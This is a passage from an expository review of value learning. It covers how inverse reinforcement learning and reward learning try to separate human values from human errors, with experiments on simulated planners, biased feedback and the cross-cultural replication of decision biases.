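Near-optimality rules out the sign flip, because a planner that seeks the worst outcome is as far from optimal as possible. It is much less useful for measuring a bias. In the table above, being close to optimal means that b is close to 1, which favors the row where the women's impatience is part of their values. The greedy explanation also meets this requirement, since everyone in it is perfectly optimal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences,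 gives a similar construction for people who choose by the Boltzmann formula. If the reward for each action is set to the logarithm of the probability that a person takes it, her behavior is optimal and the model fits perfectly, but these are generally not her true rewards. So near-optimality, like a prior over errors, helps only together with a prior over values.

When a task has a known goal, the learner can see what the planner does with one particular reward function. This rules out the flipped planner, which would try to lose, and can expose a planner that has absorbed a common value. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given this goal and some restrictions on the form beliefs could take, they could infer the server's beliefs about the chances of winning from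 the direction of each serve.

Goals are seldom as clear as they are in tennis. In his interview with Shah, Filan pointed out that knowing a goal here means knowing exactly how much a person wants each outcome. He described a partial solution from economics: paying people in lottery tickets. If someone prefers a ticket to nothing, two tickets are exactly twice as good as one, because they double the chance of the same prize. But this holds only for people who treat probabilities as expected utility theory requires, and misjudging probabilities is one of the errors a learner would want to measure. Also, knowing someone's goals reveals their planner only for those goals. Extending the result to other goals assumes that the planner is simple enough to work the same way for them, which has to be tested with evidence about people.

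A false anchor may not be detectable from the data. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialized fiction that anchored the rewards by setting the value of stopping to zero. They warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit behavior perfectly but still estimate the rewards incorrectly and make wrong predictions for new circumstances.

People's statements may contain different errors from their choices. For example, people may give less weight to the future when they act than when they say what they approve of. Suppose that Beth, who will give up at most 70 units for the good, says that it is worth 95 to her. The two figures cannot both be right, so the learner can detect an error without knowing her values, but it cannot tell where the error lies. If her statement is accurate, b is about 0.74. If she exaggerates because she would like to be a patient person,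 the good might be worth 80, and b would be about 0.88. Let q be the process that turns values into statements. Reversing the signs of p, q and everyone's values would leave both the choices and the statements unchanged, so statements can serve as an anchor only if the learner assumes something about their errors.

A fairly weak assumption about errors can make it possible to test whether people err in the same way. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares people's choices with the valuations they state, and assumes that the noise in each is symmetric, meaning that it pushes up as often as down. If the amount of noise can differ from person to person, the population can show a wide range of patterns. If the noise has the same distribution for everyone, whatever they prefer, some of those patterns are impossible, so data could contradict the claim that people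 err alike. Data could not contradict it if there were no restrictions on the planner, which maps preferences to choices. However, assuming symmetry excludes systematic bias from the start.

Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, use people's statements to sort them, while allowing those statements to be biased. A job-seeker who reports a 90 percent chance of taking a job whatever it pays differs from one who reports 90 percent only when the wage is high, even if both exaggerate. The method assumes that the same hidden traits drive what people say and what they do, and that a rich enough set of answers reveals those traits. If researchers can match each person's answers to her later choices, they can then work out how people on average would respond to a change in circumstances. If the answers and choices are in separate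 data sets, they get only upper and lower bounds on that response.

They applied the method to a survey that asked Americans under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good or bad, and later recorded what happened. According to the answers, poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect estimated from actual choices was smaller, and the combined estimate was close to it. An economist can learn from this how people behave, but not whether those who stopped working were right to. A learner of values would still have to decide whether the answers or the choices were closer to what people wanted.

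### An early test with simulated people

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested known goals and near-optimality as anchors. Their demonstrators were simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One planned optimally, one was myopic and saw only nearby rewards, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. Two others, one naive and one sophisticated, gave too much weight to the near future. The naive one set out for a large reward but stopped at a smaller one on the way, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, riskier route around it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose its moves by the Boltzmann formula, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

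In each run, the learner received 8,000 demonstrations from a single demonstrator. It modeled the demonstrator's planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate a standard algorithm for finding the best policy. When the researchers assumed some goals were known, they gave the learner the rewards for 7,000 of the grids, trained the planner on those, and then had it infer the rewards for the other 1,000. When they assumed the demonstrator was near-optimal, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent. They then adjusted the planner and the rewards to fit the demonstrator, either together or alternately.

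For comparison, they also trained planners to imitate either an optimal agent or a Boltzmann agent, without adjusting them to the demonstrator. They scored each method by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the best possible true reward this plan earned. The figures are averages over all twelve demonstrators, with ten runs from different random seeds.

| Method | Average share of the best reward |
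|---|---|
| Goals known in 7,000 grids | 89.5% |
| Near-optimal start, joint training | 86.4% |
| Near-optimal start, training by turns | 85.0% |
| Planner fixed as Boltzmann | 79.7% |
| Planner fixed as optimal | 67.0% |
| No anchor, joint training | 2.6% |
| No anchor, training by turns | −3.9% |

Without an anchor, joint training scored 2.6 percent for every one of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on which demonstrator the learner had watched. Yet this version predicted behavior best. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 percent for joint training from a near-optimal start. Choosing the method that best predicted behavior would therefore have meant choosing one that seems to have learned nothing about values.

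Both anchors beat the fixed assumptions on average. Shah told Filan that he had expected known goals to help far more than a near-optimal start, and was surprised by how small the difference was. The advantage of known goals came from two demonstrators, the noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated planners. For those two, known goals raised the score from about 76 percent under joint training to almost 99 percent. Over the other ten, the near-optimal start did slightly better, averaging 88.4 percent against 87.7. The small difference is less surprising given that most of the demonstrators were close to optimal, so the near-optimal assumption was largely true of them.

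The network itself caused a good part of the remaining loss. The researchers replaced it with an exact planning algorithm and inferred the rewards of the optimal demonstrator, who had no bias to learn. The exact planner earned 98.1 percent of the best reward. The network earned 86.9 percent with known goals, 88.5 percent with a near-optimal start and joint training, and 86.2 percent with alternating training. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a person's biases was much smaller than the loss from approximate planning.

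Their table supports this only in part. The exact planner did very well with most of the noise-free demonstrators, but it scored 8.7 percent on the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, and its average over all twelve was 71.9 percent, well below the learned planners. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten them, but the comparison did not include one. Shah told Filan that he would expect such a planner to do better than the network trained on Boltzmann behavior. The experiment does establish that using flexible planners hurt performance in 2019, when the available networks were poor at planning.

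The experiment was also a mild test of bias. An exact planner that wrongly assumed the demonstrator was optimal scored about 96 or 97 percent with the noise-free naive and sophisticated demonstrators, and higher with the overconfident and underconfident ones. Shah explained to Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward, and someone who takes a foolish route to that square still shows where it is. The student who watches a series all week never gets to what she cares about. The myopic demonstrator was closest to her case because it could miss the best reward altogether. With that demonstrator, the exact planner's score fell to 87.5 percent.

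Shah and colleagues pooled many tasks by one demonstrator rather than the behavior of many people. The algebra is the same if the people share one planner, since the learner still sees policies which that planner produced from different reward functions. The sign flip and the need for an anchor therefore carry over to a population. The scores do not carry over, because the researchers programmed each demonstrator to use exactly the same planner 8,000 times, and the experiment gives no reason to think that 8,000 people would do so. If people's planners differed, the learner would attribute those differences to their values.

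### What different people and settings can add

Economists and computer scientists have proved that behavior can identify values under certain conditions, and several of these proofs use more than one person or environment. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that if a person chooses by a known, Boltzmann-like rule, researchers can identify her rewards up to a constant by observing her in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Potential shaping creates false reward functions by adding terms that cancel along any path. Which terms cancel depends on where actions lead, so most of these false reward functions predict the wrong behavior once the environment changes.

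The choice of environment can matter more than the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two gridworlds that have the same kinds of squares in different layouts. Even unlimited feedback in the first cannot rule out some reward functions that would fail in the second, whereas feedback in the second gives a reward function that works in both. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds a similar limit for people who respond to each other's choices. A single fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to determine a player's rewards, and the method works only if some of the players are approximately optimal. In both the Cao result and the work on games, the researchers assume the part of the planner that a learner of human errors would need to discover.

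Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study the opposite of a shared planner. Their experts have the same values but look different distances into the future, and the learner doesn't know how far. For example, doctors who all want a patient to recover may differ in how soon they take the patient off a ventilator. Earlier work had shown that two experts are enough to identify the rewards, up to a constant, if the learner knows how heavily each expert discounts the future. Yao and colleagues show that if the learner has the discount rates wrong, it can find that either no reward function fits or exactly one does, and that one may misrepresent what the experts want even though it fits perfectly.

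More experts make this less likely. In experiments with more than two, Yao and colleagues found that only a small set of discount rates was compatible with any reward function, so the learner could often recover both the rates and the rewards. Rawat and Rust cite this as showing that experts with different horizons identify both, but for unknown discount rates, Yao and colleagues observed this in practice and did not prove it. The information comes from differences between the experts. If they all looked equally far ahead, they would behave alike, and a second expert would add nothing.

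People may also fall into several groups, each with its own way of choosing. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) gives conditions under which a researcher can recover how common each type is from a population's aggregate choices alone. Observing the population on several occasions makes this easier. Such results could help show whether one planner is enough for everybody, but they recover a pattern of choices for each type, which the learner would still have to divide into values and errors.

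*Discrete Choice under Congestion* (Bhattacharya and Makiranta, 2026) contains the closest result to a shared planner with an unknown bias. It studies applicants to the University of Cambridge, who apply through one of its colleges and are less likely to get an offer if many others choose the same one. Applicants may misjudge these chances, so the model includes a function that turns true probabilities into perceived ones. Bhattacharya and Makiranta prove that if the true chances vary enough between markets or choices, the data identify both this function and the applicants' preferences.

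The proof assumes that an option's attractiveness is a weighted sum of its features, that the researcher knows the true chances of an offer, and that applicants make no systematic error except in judging those chances. If the chance of an offer changes while the college stays equally attractive, any change in applications then shows how people perceive the odds.

A learner could separate Beth's values from her impatience in much the same way, by varying the delay. If she would give up 100 units to have the good today and 70 to have it next month, then b is 0.7 and the good is worth 100. This assumes that she judges today's offer correctly and that waiting does not itself make the good worth less to her, but her choices would be the same if both assumptions were false.

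## Have models of specific human errors recovered goals better?

Shah and colleagues had a neural network learn a person's errors from examples. Researchers who know something about human error can instead build a particular error into the learner and let it infer the goal. To test the proposal this way, they would need behavior from people whose goals they know, a learner that is not given those goals, and a model of error based on other people. They could then check whether the learner finds the goals more often with this model than with Boltzmann rationality. Each of the main attempts so far lacks at least one of these, most often the behavior from real people.

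### Plans that stop too early

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* that most early models of how we infer each other's goals treated mistakes as Boltzmann noise. One exception they cite is a 2016 paper by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, which modeled false beliefs and inconsistency over time. The standard model of this inconsistency is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's weight rises steeply as the reward gets close. A learner with this model can explain both the student's plan on Monday and her evenings of television with the same values, because the series outweighs the grade only when she could start watching right away.

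Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modeled the limits of planning itself. In one of their puzzles, a simulated agent walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one run, the agent wants the blue gem but uses its key on the first door in its way before collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck. Under the Boltzmann model, an agent knows the best route but sometimes fails to follow it. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead would use the key deliberately, because opening the door brings it closer to the gem.

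The agent in their model searches for a plan until it has considered a limited number of states, 38 on average in the main experiments. It follows the partial plan it has found, then plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. During the search, it picks the next state s to explore with probability

$$P(s) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{c(s) + h(s,g)}{\gamma}\right)$$

where c(s) is the cost of reaching s, h(s, g) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal g, and γ sets how random the search is. All the noise is in the planning, and the agent then does exactly what it planned.

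To find the probability of each goal, an observer has to add up all the plans that the agent might have made:

$$P(g \mid o) \propto P(g) \sum_{z} P(o \mid z)\,P(z \mid g)$$

Here o is what the observer has seen, and z is a series of partial plans. There are far too many such series to add up, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), that works with a sample of them:

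1. SIPS draws a set of hypotheses, each with one possible goal. The main experiments used ten hypotheses per goal.
2. For each hypothesis, it runs the planner with a random limit on the search, which produces a partial plan.
3. As the agent moves, SIPS advances each hypothesis one step along its plan and compares the predicted state with the observed one. Hypotheses that predict well gain weight.
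4. If a hypothesis has reached the end of its plan, or a state that the plan did not cover, SIPS runs the planner again from there. Otherwise, it does no further planning.
5. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, SIPS copies those and drops the weakest. It can also try out a different goal, or a new plan from around the point where a prediction failed, in case it dropped the right explanation too early.
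6. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by the hypotheses with that goal.

In the run with the blue gem, SIPS inferred the right goal when the agent turned toward the first door, and its inference did not change after the agent got stuck. A Boltzmann learner gave the red gem the highest probability. Its probabilities stopped changing once the agent had used up the key, because no route then led to any gem.

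Over many runs, the gain was less clear. The researchers knew the goals because they had programmed the agents, and they compared SIPS with two Boltzmann learners. The first worked out the best behavior for each goal by sampling states at random. The second sampled only states that the agents would visit, so that it could always find a route to the goal, but no observer could know those states in advance. The table gives the share of runs in which each learner ranked the true goal first, one quarter and three quarters of the way through the run.

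| Task (possible goals) | SIPS | Boltzmann, random states | Boltzmann, states known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi (3) | 53%, 67% | 33%, 92% | 42%, 86% |
| Collecting gems (3) | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 44%, 80% |
| Spelling with blocks (5) | 78%, 91% | 42%, 56% | 73%, 96% |
| Attacking computer servers (20) | 65%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 94%, 100% |

The first Boltzmann learner did no better than guessing on two of the tasks because it could not solve the planning problems in the computing time it had. Much of SIPS's advantage over it therefore comes from needing less computation. On the gem puzzles, SIPS averaged 0.86 seconds per step, while the Boltzmann learner averaged 154. The comparison with the second Boltzmann learner is more informative about the error model. SIPS was ahead at the one-quarter mark on three of the four tasks, so its model of planning helped it recognize goals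 sooner, but by the three-quarter mark the Boltzmann learner was ahead on all four. These runs included both optimal agents and agents that planned exactly as SIPS assumed, with the same settings.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested SIPS on five people, with 30 runs each. Three quarters of the way through a run, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79 percent of the gem puzzles and 73 percent of the spelling tasks. That is far better than guessing, but they did not compare SIPS with a Boltzmann learner in this test.

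Alanqary and colleagues extended the model to two other kinds of mistake. An agent could confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" when it meant "pear", or make a slip while carrying out a sound plan. After "paer", a Boltzmann model favored "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there, while human observers and the extended model favored "pear". The researchers designed the agents' paths and scored each model by how closely its inferences correlated with the guesses of 18 observers in the gem puzzles and 27 in the spelling task. The extended model's correlations were 0.87 and 0.86, both higher than the Boltzmann model's. However, the Boltzmann model also matched observers well in the spelling task when an agent planned badly but could correct the mistake within a move or two, because random slips can explain such short detours.

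A model that closely matches observers' judgments shows how people interpret mistakes, which is what Armstrong hoped to extract. But observers can all be wrong in the same way, and they may be unable to describe the assumptions they use. When the researchers asked observers of the spelling task about mistakes they had just seen, 70 percent had noticed a mistake, but observers correctly identified slips in carrying out a plan only 20 percent of the time.

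Errors can sometimes even help a learner. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan for the finding that modeling structured irrationality can improve on assuming perfect rationality. To see how biased behavior could be more informative, suppose a woman can give up 50 units now for a good that arrives next month and is worth either 80 or 120 units to her. If she is rational, she accepts in both cases, so a learner can't tell from her choice which value is right. If she gives later things half their proper weight, she accepts only if the good is worth 120, because half of 80 is less than 50. A learner that knows her bias can then tell the two cases apart. If she had to give up 100 units instead, her choice would distinguish the cases only if she were rational, because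 with the bias she would refuse in both.

### Limited foresight in people

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, applied a model of limited planning to many more people, using recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. They started from adversarial IRL, in which one network is trained to distinguish a person's moves from an imitator's. The method derives a reward function from this network and trains the imitator to earn that reward. Standard adversarial IRL assumes that people choose by the Boltzmann formula and look ahead without limit.

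Their version has several imitators that share one reward function. In the road-crossing task, these add up rewards over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and use a learned estimate for all later rewards. Another network learns how much weight to give each imitator in each state, so the planning horizon can be longer on the pavement than in front of a car. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the person's in episodes held out of training.

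| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth can vary between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth can vary between states | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary between states raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points in the first task and 9 in the second. Part of this gain came from limiting foresight at all, and part from letting the limit change within an episode. But as in Shah and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was a poor guide to values, because the most accurate method in both tasks just copied people's actions.

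Adding limited foresight changed the inferred rewards only slightly more than repeating the training did. In the road-crossing game, the rewards from the new method had an average correlation of 0.75 with those from the standard one, compared with about 0.80 between separate training runs of the new method. In the highway game, the figures were 0.86 and 0.87. Both games awarded points by a fixed rule, which is close to a known goal. But the main analysis compares the two sets of inferred rewards with each other and not with that rule, so it is hard to say which set is closer to what people wanted.

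Kim and colleagues checked whether the inferred foresight was real by comparing it with questionnaire responses. People whose planning depth varied less from state to state tended to be more anxious, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for game scores. More impulsive people seemed to change their planning depth more when they came near a vehicle, looking less far ahead when crossing the road and further ahead on the highway. The highway result was stronger, but the depth measure it relied on did not reproduce well between training runs.

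### Inferring the error when the goal is known

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) gave the learner the reward function and had it infer the error. They modeled drivers who notice only some of what is on the road. A driver picks a set of objects C to attend to, then plans as if nothing else existed. The probability of each set is

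$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\big(V(s, \pi_C) - |C| + \lambda\, n(C)\big)$$

The first term is how well the driver would really do with a plan based on C. The second subtracts one unit for each object in C, because attending to an object takes effort. In the last term, n(C) is the number of objects of one kind in C, such as patches of ice, and λ is the driver's bias toward noticing them. The full model has a term like this for each kind of object.

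In their simplest task, a driver loses 10 units for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Hitting a parked car also ends the trip, so the driver misses the 100 units for arriving. A car on ice slides sideways with probability 0.4. If it could slide only into a cone, noticing the ice saves at most 4 units, so a driver with λ = −10 will usually ignore it. If it could slide into a parked car, noticing the ice saves up to 80 units, and the same driver will usually notice it. A driver with λ = −100 will usually ignore the ice in both cases.

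Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and estimated those biases from 125 trips each. The estimates were good for cones and ice but poor for parked cars. Ignoring a parked car has such bad consequences that drivers usually notice it whatever their bias, so their trips provide little evidence of the bias. A poor estimate probably does little harm when predicting the same kind of trip, but the bias could matter where the stakes are lower or the driver judges them differently.

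They also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver's tendency to ignore ice as a liking for it. They gave IRL the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving over ice and adjust the amount of noise and the discount rate. In the scenario they chose for this test, the driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often. Under the best IRL explanation, the driver crossed the first patch, largely avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This shows that a bias can produce behavior that a few extra rewards cannot reproduce. A reward function that assigned a separate reward to every move could have done better, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies.

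The method also worked in ten traffic scenes from real roads. The other vehicles followed paths people had driven, but the drivers whose biases the learner estimated were again simulated. Twelve minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough for reliable estimates. Banerjee and colleagues leave tests on people, and inferring rewards and biases together, to future work. The method has not yet recovered anyone's goals, but if it works on people with known goals, it could help build a population prior over planners.

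### Errors in human feedback

Many language models learn from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually assumes that people choose according to the Boltzmann formula, so systematic errors in their comparisons become part of the inferred reward.

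Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested one source of such errors, mistaken beliefs about how an environment works, in a randomized trial with 211 people. They taught participants how movement worked in a gridworld, then used written instructions to change what the participants believed about it. The changed beliefs affected participants' feedback when they compared paths, corrected a path or decided when to switch the agent off. For example, a person who wrongly thinks that a short route is dangerous may prefer a detour, and a standard learner will infer that she likes the longer route. The trial gives good evidence that mistaken beliefs affect people's feedback, but it did not measure how much better a learner would do if it modeled those beliefs.

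Limited attention causes a similar problem. When people split evenly between two answers, a Boltzmann learner concludes that the answers are about equally good. But one may be much better in a way that few people notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds that a person chooses one answer over another as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is how much better she would judge the first answer to be after careful thought, β is how much of that difference gets through to her choice, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. Even if η is zero, her choices reveal only the product β·Δ, just as the woman's choices about the delayed good revealed only b·v. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate the three quantities.

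Uneven attention can also make a learner rank answers wrongly even when most people are right about every pair. Suppose that answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and that the difference between B and C is much easier to see than the other two differences. A wins 52.5 percent of the votes against B and the same share against C, while B wins 62 percent against C. A Boltzmann learner gives each answer a single score, chosen to fit all three results as closely as possible. If C scores 0, A scores about 0.27 and B about 0.33, so the learner ranks B first even though A beats it in a direct vote. Collecting more votes would make the learner more certain of this wrong ranking.

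Low attention also makes votes less informative. Even a learner that knows β needs at least

$$n \geq \frac{4(1 - 2\alpha)^2}{(\beta\Delta)^2}$$

votes to tell which of two answers is better with an error rate of at most α. For an error rate of 5 percent, that is at least 81 votes when β·Δ is 0.2, and 324 when it is 0.1. Halving people's attention thus quadruples the number of votes required.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from language models. If every model had a single score, the results for different pairs would be consistent with each other, apart from chance. About 4.2 percent of the variation was inconsistent, compared with the 2.5 percent expected from chance alone. The excess is statistically significant but small, and pooling different voters and questions could also have caused it.

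A second dataset suggests that response times could add to what a learner gets from choices. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and the experimenters knew the right answers because they had set the angles. Each choice carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but response times carried some, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A learner could use response times to help distinguish a close comparison from one where people missed something. It would still have to assume how response time relates to difficulty, and Xing did not test whether this recovers people's preferences.

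### Giving less weight to biased answers

Horter and colleagues tried to correct for biases in feedback directly. One of their examples is the Linda problem, a test by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read that Linda is a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, although the first cannot be more likely. A Boltzmann learner trained on these judgments will assign higher reward to the wrong answer.

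Their method gives each comparison its own β. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, D, that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The learner then sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k(\theta - D))}$$

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. Earlier methods reduced β for whole questions that people find difficult. Horter and colleagues instead assess the answer that the person chose, so someone who gets the Linda problem right still has a strong influence on the reward model.

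Suppose three people choose the wrong answer and one chooses the right one. If β is the same for everyone, the reward model favors the wrong answer. If β is 0.1 for each wrong choice and 0.9 for the right one, the reward model favors the right answer because its total weight is larger (0.9 versus 0.3).

For their main experiment, Horter and colleagues took about 29,000 test questions covering 29 cognitive biases and paired the least biased answer to each with the most biased one. They treated the least biased answer as what people would prefer on reflection. The researchers generated the preferences, in different mixtures, instead of collecting feedback from people. They then trained one language model with β fixed at 1 and another with the adjusted β, and measured how often each model gave the least biased answer to new questions.

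| Biased preferences per unbiased one | Fixed β | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model gave the least biased answer 42.4 percent of the time. When biased preferences outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, training with the Boltzmann assumption made the model far worse than it had been before, while training with the adjusted β made it considerably better. Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly as a β of 1. The adjusted β also beat fixed values on a smaller set of 205 questions, with 49.2 percent against about 10 percent, although only 21 of those questions were in the final test.

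This is the largest gain over Boltzmann rationality in any of these experiments, but most of it depends on how accurately the judge can identify the more biased answer. For the 21 biases where the judge did so more than 85 percent of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four where it did so less than 55 percent of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find where the judge tended to rank the answers the wrong way round, and reversed its scores in those cases. The judge supplies outside information about which answers are mistakes, and the results show that a learner can make good use of it.

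The experiment supports part of the proposal, since general knowledge of human biases helped a learner find the right answer despite biased choices. But every question had one answer that everyone was supposed to prefer, so the learner never had to infer what a particular person wanted. It also never faced a question on which everyone made the same mistake, since even with five biased preferences for each unbiased one, a sixth of the preferences favored the right answer. Lowering β can reduce the weight of a mistaken choice, but it cannot make that choice evidence for the right answer. If everyone chose the feminist bank teller, the learner would need a model of how the error works to infer from their choices what they would have preferred without it.

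## How alike are people's errors?

A model of error built from other people's choices helps a learner interpret one woman's choices only if she errs roughly as they do. In the example of the delayed good, the learner could narrow down the good's value because we supposed that everyone's b lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Much of the evidence on whether real errors are that similar concerns averages. A bias can appear in the average for every country studied even if many people in those countries don't have it.

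### Averages around the world

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. It includes loss aversion and probability weighting. Probability weighting means treating chances as larger or smaller than they are, typically by giving too much weight to small ones. For example, most people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but most prefer a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. The second choice is the same as the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, anyone who prefers the sure 3,000 should also prefer the 25 percent chance of 3,000.

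Kahneman and Tversky asked between 64 and 141 people each of their questions. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, asked 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the original 20. They compared answers to pairs of questions like the two above, and 12 of the 13 comparisons came out as they had in 1979, ten of them in every country. Most effects were smaller than in the original study, but the result is about as good as any evidence psychology offers that people in general depart from expected utility theory in these ways.

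Individual answers were much less uniform. Averaged over the 13 comparisons, 47 percent of answer pairs fit prospect theory but not expected utility theory, 44 percent fit both, and 9 percent fit neither. So a typical effect replicated even though fewer than half of the participants showed it. The most common number of departures from expected utility theory per person was five. An earlier study in one country, in which most participants had trouble with numbers, found that the most common number was two and that nobody showed all nine of the departures it tested.

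Choices over time follow a similar pattern. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between smaller sums now and larger ones later, with amounts scaled to local incomes. In the United States, the first choice was between $500 now and $550 in a year. Someone who takes the $500 but would rather have $550 in two years than $500 in one shows present bias, which means putting extra weight on whatever is available immediately. The researchers also tested for four other inconsistencies. One was discounting gains more than losses, as when a person would rather receive $500 now than $550 later but would also rather pay $500 now than $550 later.

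All five inconsistencies appeared in all 61 countries, but even the most common, the difference between gains and losses, appeared in only 40.1 percent of participants. Fifty-four percent showed at least one inconsistency, and only 2 percent showed four. A score from 0 to 19 measured how strongly each participant preferred to receive gains early and make payments late. National averages ranged widely, from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but differences between countries never explained more than 20 percent of the variation in scores. They explained between 2 and 8 percent of the variation in each inconsistency.

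These figures are weakened by the use of hypothetical choices and by the loss of nearly half of the original responses, which the researchers discarded because people had rushed, stopped early or failed an attention check. Some of the variation may also not be error. People in countries with very high inflation strongly preferred money now, which is sensible when prices may double in a year. A learner that read their choices as impatience would mistake a sensible response to inflation for a bias in how they make decisions.

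How researchers present the options matters too. In *Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anlló, Bavard and colleagues found that culture has more influence on choices between options that people read about than on choices between options that they learn about by trying them. Most of the evidence in this field comes from the first kind of choice, so it might exaggerate how much everyday errors differ between cultures.

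### Half of Americans may not be loss averse

Loss aversion is perhaps the best-known bias in behavioral economics, and a learner's programmers would probably include it first. In the usual formula, which Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, also use, a person values a change of x dollars at

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\rho} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{\rho} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

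where ρ sets how quickly additional money loses its appeal and λ sets how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. Someone with λ above 1 is loss averse, and someone with λ below 1 is loss tolerant. A meta-analysis of more than 150 studies puts the average λ at 1.96, so that losing $10 hurts about as much as winning $20 pleases.

Chapman and colleagues offered people a coin toss that would win them $10 or lose them $12. On average the gamble loses a dollar, and anyone with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.96 should refuse it. Among 437 students, 28 percent accepted, compared with 60 percent in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans.

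A single choice cannot separate λ from ρ, so Chapman and colleagues also estimated both for each person, using a method in which each new question is based on the person's earlier answers. They repeated this in several samples.

| Group | Share who were loss tolerant |
|---|---|
| US general population, three measurements | 57%, 47%, 55% |
| Students, three measurements | 32%, 22%, 16% |
| Members of the general population under 35 with a college education | 31% |
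| Average of eleven earlier studies | 33% |

The last two rows suggest why the earlier literature found so much loss aversion. Most of its participants were students, and Americans who resemble students behave like students. Some of the earlier tests also could not have detected loss tolerance. In one well-known study of the general population, none of the 56 lotteries had a negative expected value, so even very loss-tolerant participants had no opportunity to show their tolerance.

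When nothing could be lost, 39 percent of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90, compared with 49 percent of students. An earlier study, *Testing the Waters* (Snowberg and Yariv, 2018), compared almost all of a university's students with a representative American sample and with online workers. Chapman and colleagues cite it for the same finding that the public is more risk averse than students. A prior fitted to students would therefore underestimate the public's willingness to risk losses and overestimate its willingness to take risks in general.

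Chapman and colleagues also asked 87 economists to predict how many people would accept the coin toss. On average, they guessed 31 percent for the students, which was nearly right, and 30 percent for the general population, which was half the true figure. Only 10 percent of the economists said they would accept the gamble themselves. They know the literature on human error well, but they seem to have assumed that everyone else resembles the people they usually study. A population prior based on expert opinion would have included the same mistake.

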